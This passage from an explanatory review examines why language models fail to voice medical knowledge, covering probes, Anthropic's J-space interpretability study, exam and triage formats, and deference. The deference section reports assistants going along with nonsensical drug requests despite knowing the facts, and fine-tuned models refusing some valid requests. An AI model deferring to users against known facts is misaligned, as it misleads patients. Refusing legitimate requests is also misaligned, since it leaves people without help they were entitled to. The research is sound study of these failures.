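The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four subjects. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best external score. This difference is relative, so if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, the probe would rank 70% correctly. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, and nobody has explained the difference.

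In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 tries. The figure was still 7.2% when Gekhman and colleagues also required that the model had generated no other correct wording and had given the reference answer a probability below 1%.

This limits the gain from sampling many answers and picking the best. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the sampled answers had always included the right one.

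### Recognising an answer and producing one

Students who cannot name the cause of Koplik spots may still pick measles from a list. Gekhman and colleagues' probe had a similar advantage, because the model had already processed the right answer when the probe scored it. The probe only had to recognise that answer, whereas a model answering a question has to find it among everything it could write.

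P(True) allows for this, since the model sees the proposed answer there too. It was the best external score in every comparison, and it is much of the reason Llama's gap was small. So part of what looks like hidden knowledge is knowledge the model expresses when someone suggests the answer. The rest is harder to explain this way, because the probe also beat P(True). *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a similar result. The model was shown all the options, but probes trained to identify the right one still did better than the model's own choices.

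A gap between recognising and producing can also come from how answers are marked. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) further trained a Llama model on medical exam questions, and its accuracy on general trivia fell from 65.0% to 44.0%. On a subset also tested as multiple choice, written answers got much worse while multiple-choice accuracy barely changed. It looks as if the medical training had left the model unable to produce facts it still held.

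Chen and colleagues then examined 300 questions that the model had got right before the training and wrong after it. In 77.3% of these cases, the answer failed the strict marking because of its format or length. Adding four worked examples to the prompt recovered 90% of the 300. Calderon and Gekhman and their colleagues largely avoid this problem by using language models as markers, which accept different wordings. When Calderon and colleagues compared two such markers, the markers agreed on 98.2% of answers.

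### How much the probe contributes

*Inside-Out* trained its probe on 2,000 questions with marked answers but used no training for the external scores. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the training set, so the probe could not have memorized the answers, though it could still have learned what right answers tend to look like.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) present the strongest challenge to hidden knowledge. They asked a small model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. A probe on its activations still separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen valid conclusion scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

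Villuri and colleagues then ranked the conclusions by the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no". This worked almost as well, with an AUC of 0.89. The model was so biased towards "yes" that it gave that answer even for the conclusions it ranked lowest. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%, and four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect. In a model with eight billion parameters, the probe improved on the output scores by only 0.008. They conclude that most of what other researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities.

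This explanation doesn't directly apply to Gekhman and colleagues' results. K depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same bias to every answer doesn't change that order. The probe also beat P(True), which is an output score of the kind that Villuri and colleagues recommend as a comparison.

Villuri and colleagues also found that when models had to write the conclusions themselves, a classifier using ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This is more of a problem for Gekhman and colleagues, because their probe may also have relied on visible features. The name of a spouse or a company offers fewer such clues than a sentence of logic, but a classifier trained only on the answers' text would still be a fairer comparison for the probe than three untrained scores. Villuri and colleagues' evidence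 is also limited, since they used artificial tasks and no model with more than eight billion parameters.

A probe might also pick up how hard a question is for models in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or a different model's activations for the same question. Overall, the other model's activations worked about as well, partly because two models succeed or fail together on about 80% of factual questions. On the questions where the models differed, a model's own activations had an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. This suggests that the activations carry only a little information about what this particular model can retrieve.

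Even then, the information may reflect how the model retrieves an answer more than whether the answer is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that models produce false answers based on strong associations through nearly the same internal steps as true ones. A model that strongly associates "rash" with "rubella" might therefore look much the same inside whether "rubella" is the right answer or the wrong one.

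### Hidden, or waiting for the right context?

Calderon and colleagues interpret hidden knowledge differently, suggesting that facts which seem accessible only through a model's activations may be encoded facts that the model could produce in the right context. Gekhman and colleagues put each question in a single wording and never supplied a passage from which the model might have learned the fact. A model that fails to write "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 tries might write it easily halfway through an encyclopedia entry on Swedish buses.

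A very small cue can be enough for a model to produce an answer it had missed. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that 16 open models had answered wrongly and supplied only the first token of the right answer. The models then completed the answer correctly in between a fifth and a half of cases, even though the researchers excluded single-token answers. Random or wrong first tokens lowered accuracy. The cue helped more when the model had ranked the right first token higher. It fixed about two thirds of the errors when that token had been among the model's top five choices, though not the first, and fewer than a third when it had ranked lower than 1,000th.

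Some of this help is new information, since anyone who hears that the disease begins with "mea" has a good chance of guessing measles. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right first tokens with wrong ones that were equally probable and led to the same type of answer. The models continued the right ones more confidently, which guessing from the first letters would not explain. Writing out their reasoning also let the models correct most of the errors that the cue fixed. Without the answer key, however, searching over possible first letters helped little, because the models ranked their own wrong start higher.

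These results make Calderon and colleagues' reading plausible for at least some hidden facts, but they don't show that the two definitions are equivalent. A behavioural test can find a fact only if the model produces it in one of the contexts the researchers try. Otherwise the fact counts as missing, even if a probe could rank it first. A direct test would take the 9% of questions in *Inside-Out* whose answers the models never produced, give the models suitable source passages, and count how many they could then complete.

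### Clinical judgement

Both studies measure single facts with one right answer, and neither chose its facts for their medical importance. A doctor also has to combine facts, decide which matter for the patient, and judge how good the evidence is. A model could score perfectly on both measures and still be bad at all three.

Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025), in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, tested models on inferences from clinical trials, such as whether a treatment had caused an effect. For each problem, they also checked whether the model had the facts it needed. The models often had the facts and still drew the wrong conclusion. Their conclusions were quite consistent across attempts, so repeated sampling would not have helped much. The facts the models had could all count as known in Calderon and colleagues' scheme.

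Something similar happens in diagnosis. *CLExEval* (2026) examined failed diagnoses to see whether the right one had appeared anywhere in the model's written reasoning. It had appeared in 44% of 100 failures for HuatuoGPT, a medical model, and in about 69% of failures for the general-purpose GPT-4o mini. In these cases, the model recalled the right diagnosis but erred later, in weighing it against others. When the right diagnosis never appears, this method cannot show whether the model lacks the knowledge or failed to recall it.

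*The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested 22 open models on how strong the evidence for a clinical claim is. Probes recovered the evidence grade from every model's activations, but the grades the models stated were no better than chance. The internal signal was no clearer in larger models, and was often weaker. The objections to probes apply here too, since the probes may be detecting differences in wording between well-supported and weak claims. If the signal does reflect the evidence itself, a patient who asks one of these models how far to trust its advice will get an answer that leaves this information out.

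## Why a model can use information for one task and not for another

Information that never appears in a model's answer may affect what the model writes. For example, when a model continues a text set in narrow lines, it starts each new line at about the right place, so its activations must encode the current line's length. But this length isn't normally in a form the model can report.

In July 2026 Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this difference, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that it can use only a small part of its activations, which they call the *J-space*, for reporting and flexible reasoning. The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that specialised brain systems work mostly on their own and share selected information through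 a common channel with limited capacity.

### Finding the words a model could say

To study this, researchers need to turn the residual stream at a middle layer into something they can read. An older method, the *logit lens*, treats the vector h_l at layer l as if it were the final one. It applies the matrix W_U, which the model normally uses at the very end to give every token a score:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(h_l)).

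Here "norm" rescales the vector, as the model does before its last step, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. Geva and colleagues used nearly the same method to find "Marvel" and "armor" in the vector for "Iron Man".

The logit lens works well in late layers. In earlier ones it often gives meaningless fragments, because models represent the same concept differently at different depths. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for this. For a vector at layer l and position t, Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change would alter the final vector at the same position and at every later position t′. These rates of change form a matrix called a Jacobian, and the J-lens uses its average:

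J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over many texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U norm(J_l h_l)).

The average covers 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. In a single text, a small change to an activation might make "measles" more likely only because the next line happens to be a question about childhood diseases. Averaging over many texts largely cancels out such coincidences and leaves the activation's general tendency to make the model output "measles", now or later. The J-lens therefore lists words that the activation tends to make the model output at some point, even if the model is about to output something else. If J_l left every vector unchanged, the J-lens would be the same as the logit lens.

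An independent explainer, *J-Space* (2026), illustrates the difference with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", given to Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first in layers 22 to 24. Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six kinds of prompt for which they knew the unspoken intermediate step. The J-lens recovered that step more reliably on all six, although its advantage was modest on questions that need two facts in sequence.

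In the study's closest example to medicine, a user who has taken Tylenol (paracetamol) writes that "all my pain is gone". When the dose was 8,000 mg, a dangerous overdose, the top words in the J-lens at "is" included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING", before the user had asked for anything. For a standard dose of 1,000 mg, they included "safely" and "safe". In the base model, the top words at this point included "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The base model's replies in such tests were similar to the post-trained model's, so post-training seems to have made the assessment of the dose appear earlier.

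### How small the J-space is

For each token in the vocabulary, the J-lens provides one vector per layer, the direction that makes the model more likely to say that token. The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combining enough of these vectors can produce practically any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore count an activation as part of the J-space only if it is a sum of a few J-lens vectors, usually at most 25, with positive weights. They split every other activation into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder.

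About 25 J-lens vectors are active at a typical position in the middle layers (about 38% to 92% of the way through the model). Together they account for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. The number of separate ideas is smaller, because several vectors may describe one object or scene, as the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache point out in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* When Sonnet 4.5 processed lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer.

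The rest of the network is unusually well connected to this small part. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. Gurnee and colleagues also identified the 1% of attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) that do the most to copy J-space contents between positions. During ordinary prediction, switching these heads off changed the model's top choice for the next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when they added a concept to the activations and asked the model what it detected, switching the heads off lowered its success rate from 54% to 9%.

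### Swapping "spider" for "ant"

A word in a J-lens list might be a by-product that the model never uses. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing one such word with another. Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it appears in the J-lens at the middle layers. The researchers measured how much of the activation lay along the "spider" vector and how much along the "ant" vector, then swapped the two amounts and left everything else unchanged. The model then answered "6".

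This is a *two-hop question*, which needs two facts in sequence and never states the first. On 50 such questions, replacing the unstated step with a random alternative of the same kind produced the answer that matched the alternative in 70% of cases for both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the animal vectors took effect earlier than swapping the number vectors, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the "spider" vector already contained some of the "8" vector, both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

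A model might use the same concept just as well from elsewhere in its activations, so these swaps don't show that the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore made new concept vectors without the J-lens, by averaging a model's activations over prompts that involve a concept and subtracting the average for other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped each part separately in two experiments. In one, the model chose an item from a category, such as a sport, and named it. In the other, it answered 90 two-hop questions.

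| | Naming a chosen item | Two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the concept's variance in the J-space part | 6–7% | about 10–15% |
| Success when swapping the J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| Success when swapping the J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Success when swapping the remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Success when swapping the remainder, with re-entry blocked | 0% | 6% |

A swap succeeded in the naming experiment if the new item rose into the model's top five predictions, and in the two-hop experiment if the new answer came first. Later layers might detect a concept in the remainder and write it back into the J-space. The bottom row shows the results when the researchers prevented this by holding the relevant J-space values at their original level. The remainder then lost nearly all its effect. Most of what represents a concept in the activations therefore contributes almost nothing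 to naming it or reasoning from it.

### Practised tasks and flexible ones

Comparing tasks that use the same information helps show what the remainder does. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish without naming the language, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model now said the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It could also still tell that someone had inserted a French sentence, although the J-space now represented the surrounding text as French too. Results for eight passages followed the same pattern.

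"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, including the ones the swap did not affect. So a word's presence in the J-lens does not prove that the model is using it for the current task.

Line length gave a different result. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with regular line breaks, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing every count in the forties to one in the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and the model answered "46". The same change made it answer "65". When they asked for only the first letter of the count, the model answered "F", for "forty", and the change turned this into "S". Across 11 passages the model did all three tasks correctly almost every time, so the count must have been available throughout, but it entered the J-space only when the model had to report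 it or use it in an unusual way.

Gurnee and colleagues call tasks that don't depend on the J-space *automatic*, and contrast them with *flexible* uses of information, such as answering an arbitrary question about it. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, suggests why a network might develop both in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. If many parts of a network produce a concept and many others use it, it is efficient for them all to represent it in the same direction. But two parts can use a format that no other part shares if only one of them uses what the other produces. Counting characters to place a line break could be such a case.

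A single calculation can involve processing both inside and outside the J-space. For "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 had 21, 42 and 49 in its J-space, in that order. Replacing 21 with 63 there made 133 the top answer, which is the result of the remaining steps (63 × 2 + 7). But replacing the 4 or the 17 had practically no effect, so the model apparently did the first addition outside the J-space and used the J-space for its result.

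Whether a model needs a concept in the J-space can also depend on the instruction. Researchers tested 63 examples that each implied a concept, such as a sentence about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, which implied France. When they removed the implied concept from the early J-space layers, the model could still name it. But when told to name something else, such as a country other than France, it gave the forbidden answer about five times as often as before the removal.

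This distinction may help explain why probes find more than models report. In one test, a past-tense sentence moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, although "past" remained far down the J-lens ranking. The probe had detected something that the model represented but could not readily name. Some of the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues measured may be like this, but nobody has checked their questions with the J-lens.

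### What a model loses without the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each position, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. They did this at three strengths, each covering a different range of layers.

Under the strongest version of the intervention, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Scores barely changed on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, or on classifying sentiment, judging grammar and finding answers in a given passage. But on translation, summaries, analogies, sonnets and the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the altered Sonnet 4.5 did worse than an unaltered Haiku 4.5. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think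 the written steps hold some of the intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to hold internally.

In ordinary text, the ablation mostly did not change the predicted next word. The predictions it did change often depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the topic of a clinical paper. In those cases the model still wrote fluently, but its continuation was generic, and a reader who didn't know the subject might not notice.

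### What this explains about failures of recall

A model can fail to use a stored fact in its answer at two points. The question may not supply the right cue, as with the invented biographies, so the model never retrieves the fact. Or the model may retrieve the fact in a form that it can use only for certain practised tasks. The J-space experiments make this second failure plausible. For example, a model might continue a case report in a way that fits Addison's disease, yet fail to use the diagnosis when a doctor asks whether a particular drug is safe.

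The study does not show that this happens on its own, though. In the Spanish and line-length experiments, the model answered almost every question correctly until the researchers intervened, because asking the question was enough to make the model use the information. The researchers did not check whether facts the model had stored but failed to recall were missing from the J-space. They also did not test medical advice. The Tylenol message shows that an assessment of a dose can enter the J-space, but they did not remove the assessment to see whether the advice got worse.

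They also class one-step factual recall, such as answering a question from a single stored fact, as automatic. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, likewise lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve the J-space. If so, a missing J-space entry cannot explain why a model fails to name measles as the cause of Koplik spots, because that answer needs only one fact.

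The evidence does not fit this classification neatly. The ablation greatly lowered scores on TriviaQA, where the model must produce the answer, but not on MMLU, where the right answer is among the options. Swaps can also redirect one-step recall. When "France" was changed to "China" in the J-space, Sonnet 4.5 gave Beijing as the capital of France, Chinese as its language and Asia as its continent. It seems likely that a model can pick out a familiar fact without the J-space but often relies on it to produce one. This would fit the gap between recognising and producing answers that Calderon and colleagues found, although MMLU and TriviaQA differ in too many other ways for the comparison to establish this explanation.

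The France experiment also shows that the method works better for some concepts than for others. Across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, swaps produced the answer matching the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials for countries and in none for numbers. They failed mainly where the original concept had been weak in the J-lens before the swap. Either the model was handling these concepts outside the J-space, or the J-lens had not found the directions the model uses for them.

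### How far the findings extend

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can only identify concepts that fit into a single token. For "photosynthesis" it produced only "phot". This is a serious limitation in medicine, where many drug and disease names span several tokens. Gurnee and colleagues tried to get round it by averaging activations from passages that lead up to a given word, for each of about 12,700 common words. With these vectors they could swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven, which changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the vectors sometimes pointed to the final answer too early and missed the steps before it.

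A list of words also leaves out how the words relate to each other. If "penicillin", "allergy" and "rash" all appear, the list doesn't show whether the model has identified a penicillin allergy or ruled one out. Some lists make no sense to the researchers, and lists from the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The model may not have anything reportable in those layers yet, or the J-lens may be failing to find it.

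Gurnee and colleagues chose tasks that seemed clearly automatic or clearly flexible, and they have no way to predict whether a new task will need the J-space. They suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space, but then it would be circular to say that a task doesn't need the J-space because it is automatic.

The main experiments all used Claude models. Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of them on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, with a J-lens averaged over only 25 texts. Nanda considers the core claims replicated, but the results were mixed. Swaps had a weak positive effect on what the model reported. The tests with several languages and with misspelled words worked, but those with poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks these failures may be due to mistakes by his team or to a weaker model.

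The result for two-hop questions matters more here, because the original two-hop results are the clearest evidence that the J-space carries reasoning as well as reports. Swapping the unstated step did change Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. This leaves open the simpler explanation that "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness and the model never goes through the country as a separate step. Nanda suspects that his questions were too easy, and he finds the evidence from Claude convincing because there the unstated step took effect before the answer did. Still, this replication did not confirm the two-hop results on a model from another company.

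The other commentators mostly discuss the comparison with the brain. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, call the discovery a landmark but note that the brain sustains its workspace through feedback loops, which a single pass through a language model lacks. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study the possible consciousness and moral status of AI systems, add that the theory assumes separate specialised modules, which the study did not find. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether this involves subjective experience, and Butlin and his co-authors remain highly uncertain.

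A question can bring information into the J-space, and so can a form of training that Gurnee and colleagues call counterfactual reflection training, but they have not identified the mechanism that selects which information enters. This is the study's largest gap for anyone who wants a model to apply what it knows about medicine.

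## How other learned patterns displace medical knowledge

Even when medical knowledge reaches a model's activations, it competes with other learned patterns to influence the next word. A question about smoking in pregnancy may bring up not only facts about tobacco and the fetus, but also how people argue on forums, how examiners word their options, or how an assistant keeps a user happy.

### How several patterns produce one answer

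Because the residual stream is a sum, the score that the model's final matrix gives to "No" is, apart from a rescaling, a sum too:

score("No") = u · x_0 + u · f_1 + u · f_2 + … + u · f_n,

where u is the row of the matrix that belongs to "No" and f_i is what layer i has added. "Yes" has its own row and its own sum. The ratio of the two probabilities depends only on the difference between the scores:

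P("No") / P("Yes") = e^(score("No") − score("Yes")).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that medical facts raise the score of "No" by 3 relative to "Yes", while the style of a careless forum thread raises "Yes" by 4. "Yes" is then ahead by 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as "No". The facts have affected the scores, but not enough to make "No" the more likely answer. If the same question appears in text that reads like a midwife's leaflet, the forum pattern may add nothing, and "No" becomes about 20 times as likely as "Yes".

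In real models, one layer can contribute to several patterns, and later layers work from the output of earlier ones, so a pattern may also stop the model from retrieving a fact in the first place.

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had the fact. A model that never learned anything about tobacco and pregnancy would also prefer "Yes" by 2.7 to 1 if the forum pattern added just 1, but it would have no preference in the leaflet. Researchers can therefore keep the medical content of a question the same, change whatever triggers the other pattern, and see whether the right answer appears. Some studies do this much better than others, and the weak ones can't rule out that the model never had the knowledge.

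### Imitation

A base model continues a text as its likely author would, including the mistakes. *TruthfulQA* (2021) was an early attempt to measure the resulting "imitative falsehoods", false answers that models give because people often write them, with a set of test questions. Scaling up alone was unlikely to solve this problem, because bigger models are better at predicting what people write, and on some subjects people mostly write the myth. Without worked examples to follow, the large models of 2021 were much less truthful than humans on these questions.

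The questions need no specialist knowledge, and *TruthfulQA* warns that a good score would not show that a model is truthful in a specialised field. A bad score could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is imitating a common error despite having it. Imitation is a good explanation of GPT-3's wrong answer about smoking in pregnancy, because warnings against it are so common that the model has probably learned them. But if patients discuss an obscure drug interaction far more often than pharmacologists do, a model may have learned only the patients' version. It would then give the same wrong answer even when writing as a midwife.

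Post-training has made a well-informed assistant the default character, and errors have become less common since. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, when tested on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. It was also less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI also monitors ChatGPT's health replies automatically, and the share with at least one suspected factual problem fell by 71% in the two months to June 2026. These figures cover errors of every kind, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from less imitation and how much from better knowledge.

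### Exam habits

Exam questions have patterns of their own. On a medical exam, a young woman with joint pain and a butterfly-shaped rash across her cheeks nearly always has lupus. A model that has processed thousands of such questions could learn to pick "lupus" whenever these words appear, without being able to answer much else about the disease.

Ordinary exam scores no longer reveal much about this displacement, because they are close to the maximum. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% correctly, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%.

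Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 multiple-choice exam questions from MedQA, a standard benchmark, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was the correct choice for 68 of them. A model that works out the answer before looking for it in the list should handle this change well, since it will find its answer missing and choose the new option.

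All six models did worse, even with prompts to reason step by step. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two trained to think before answering, lost the least. DeepSeek-R1 fell by 9 percentage points, from 93% to 84%, and o3-mini by 16 points, from 96% to 79%. Llama-3.3-70B fell by 38 points, from 81% to 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o lost between 26 and 37 points, though the article's text and table differ on which model lost how much.

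Bedi and colleagues take these falls as a sign that models match patterns more than they reason. For some questions, the models may have learned only which option goes with which description. But a model could have the knowledge and fail to use it because it habitually chooses whichever listed option sounds best. The altered questions are also harder in one respect. In the article's example, where the original answer was "Reassurance", a student may know that reassurance is the best next step without being sure that every other option is wrong. The 32 questions that dropped out suggest that ruling out the other options is often hard. The study had no comparison group of doctors.

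Asking the same 68 questions without options would help show whether the models knew the answers. If a model wrote "reassurance" but still chose a wrong letter from the altered list, the exam format would be displacing something it knew. The six models are also old, so current models' scores may fall by a different amount.

### When the answer has to be a letter

A later set of experiments comes closer to this test because it varies the answer format. It was a response to Ramaswamy and colleagues, who reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. In that study, the model had to answer with a letter from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), use only the information given, and ask no questions.

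In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models a description of a severe asthma attack, 25 times in each of two answer formats. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care every time. Two Claude models got it right every time in both formats. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for the three models' failures, since the case was the same and only the form of the answer changed.

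It would be tempting to conclude that exam formats hide what models know, and an earlier version of the paper did say something like this. The researchers then repeated the test with the 60 original cases and six models. They used each case in its original wording and in a patient's words with the same facts, and asked for either a letter or free text. (The original letter format also asked for an explanation and a confidence score.)

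| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Answers in the accepted range | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time the models did better when they answered with a letter. The last column covers only four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood when the body lacks insulin. For a patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis but no test results, the models chose "emergency department" in all 12 runs when they had to give a letter. In free text, they typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the values were high or they couldn't check them. The language models that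 marked the answers mostly scored this advice as C, "within 24–48 hours".

So a good part of the apparent failure came from making the model reduce a conditional plan to one of four letters. By a rough keyword count, 60% of the free-text answers made the next step depend on information the model didn't have. A clinician read 23 of the answers, most chosen because they were hard to score, and considered 20 safe. The clinician also doubted that the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma cases, which accounted for 28 of the 33 errors behind the original 51.6% error rate.

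Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that their design can't fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. In the first asthma experiment, the advice itself seems to have changed, because three models wrote "go now" and then picked a letter that meant waiting. They also cite work on small open models in which medical features were active while the model processed the case but inactive at the position where it chose the letter.

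### Deference

Assistants also learn to do what the user asks, and they can comply even when they know a fact that contradicts the request. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with drugs that have two names. Tylenol, for instance, is a US brand name for acetaminophen, which is also called paracetamol. A model that knows Tylenol and acetaminophen are the same drug has the information it needs to reject a nonsensical request such as "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol."

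The team had already found that all five of its models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. But when the models got requests that treated the two names as different drugs, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied for all 50 pairs of names, and Llama3-8B complied for 47. Llama3-70B refused most often, but only for 21 pairs.

Changing the prompt made a large difference. When the prompt told the model it was allowed to refuse, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 refused 32, but the two Llama models hardly changed. When the prompt also told the model to recall how the names were related, GPT-4o and GPT-4 each refused 47 requests and correctly explained why. Llama3-70B refused 46 and GPT-4o-mini refused 31. Llama3-8B also began to refuse, but mostly without giving the right reason.

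These results are better evidence of displaced knowledge than the altered exam questions, because the researchers had tested the knowledge separately. GPT-4o refused in 31 cases when it was given only permission to refuse. That permission contains no pharmacology, so in these cases the model could evidently use the fact already and had been going along with the user. Another 16 refusals came only with the reminder, so retrieval may have been part of the problem there. In those cases, the model may have been able to match the names in a quiz but not to retrieve the match when someone asked for a comparison, much as a model may recall a fact in one direction only.

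Whoever writes the reminder must already know the factual error in the request, and as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can write one in advance for every mistaken request. A patient who doesn't know that Tylenol is acetaminophen won't know to write a reminder saying so.

They therefore also trained two of the models further on 300 illogical requests about drugs, each paired with a clear refusal. On 100 similar requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. The models also refused more requests containing the same kind of mistake about singers, writers' pen names and places, although the training data covered none of these subjects. Their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks barely changed.

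It is less clear that the training taught the models to apply what they know. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 of its 100 refusals and Llama3-8B in 70 of its 99, so some refusals may be a response to the form of the request. The models also became warier of sensible requests, with GPT-4o-mini carrying out 15 of 20 and Llama3-8B only 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a good balance because the models explained their refusals, but a pharmacist might think Llama3-8B refused too many valid requests.

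Deference probably comes partly from training assistants on human ratings. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* says this training rewards answers that people like, and cites work by Sharma and colleagues that found such deference in five assistants. The article gives the example of a patient who asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A therapist would try to disprove the fear, but a model may go through unlikely scenarios in a soothing tone and leave the fear intact.

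Ratings from patients may not do much to correct this, because patients have trouble telling good medical answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to the kinds of questions patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences in accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople liked all three models about equally, and they tended to find ChatGPT's more accurate and complete answers harder to understand. The group was small and rather young, but the result fits Wentworth's 2021 warning about advice that only looks good.

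### What happens in conversations with real people

In all these experiments, researchers decided what to tell the model. Patients describing their own symptoms may leave out the detail that would have brought up the right disease. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), for which they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK in 2024.

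Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions worth considering. Each participant imagined being the patient, then named possible conditions and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or their usual method, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

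| Who named at least one relevant condition? | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The model, when given the whole scenario | 94.9% |
| The model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| The participant, after the conversation | under 34.5% |

People without an assigned model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. Without users, the models chose the right action in only 56.3% of cases, so they had trouble judging urgency even on their own. GPT-3 had shown the same imbalance between naming an illness and judging how urgent it was.

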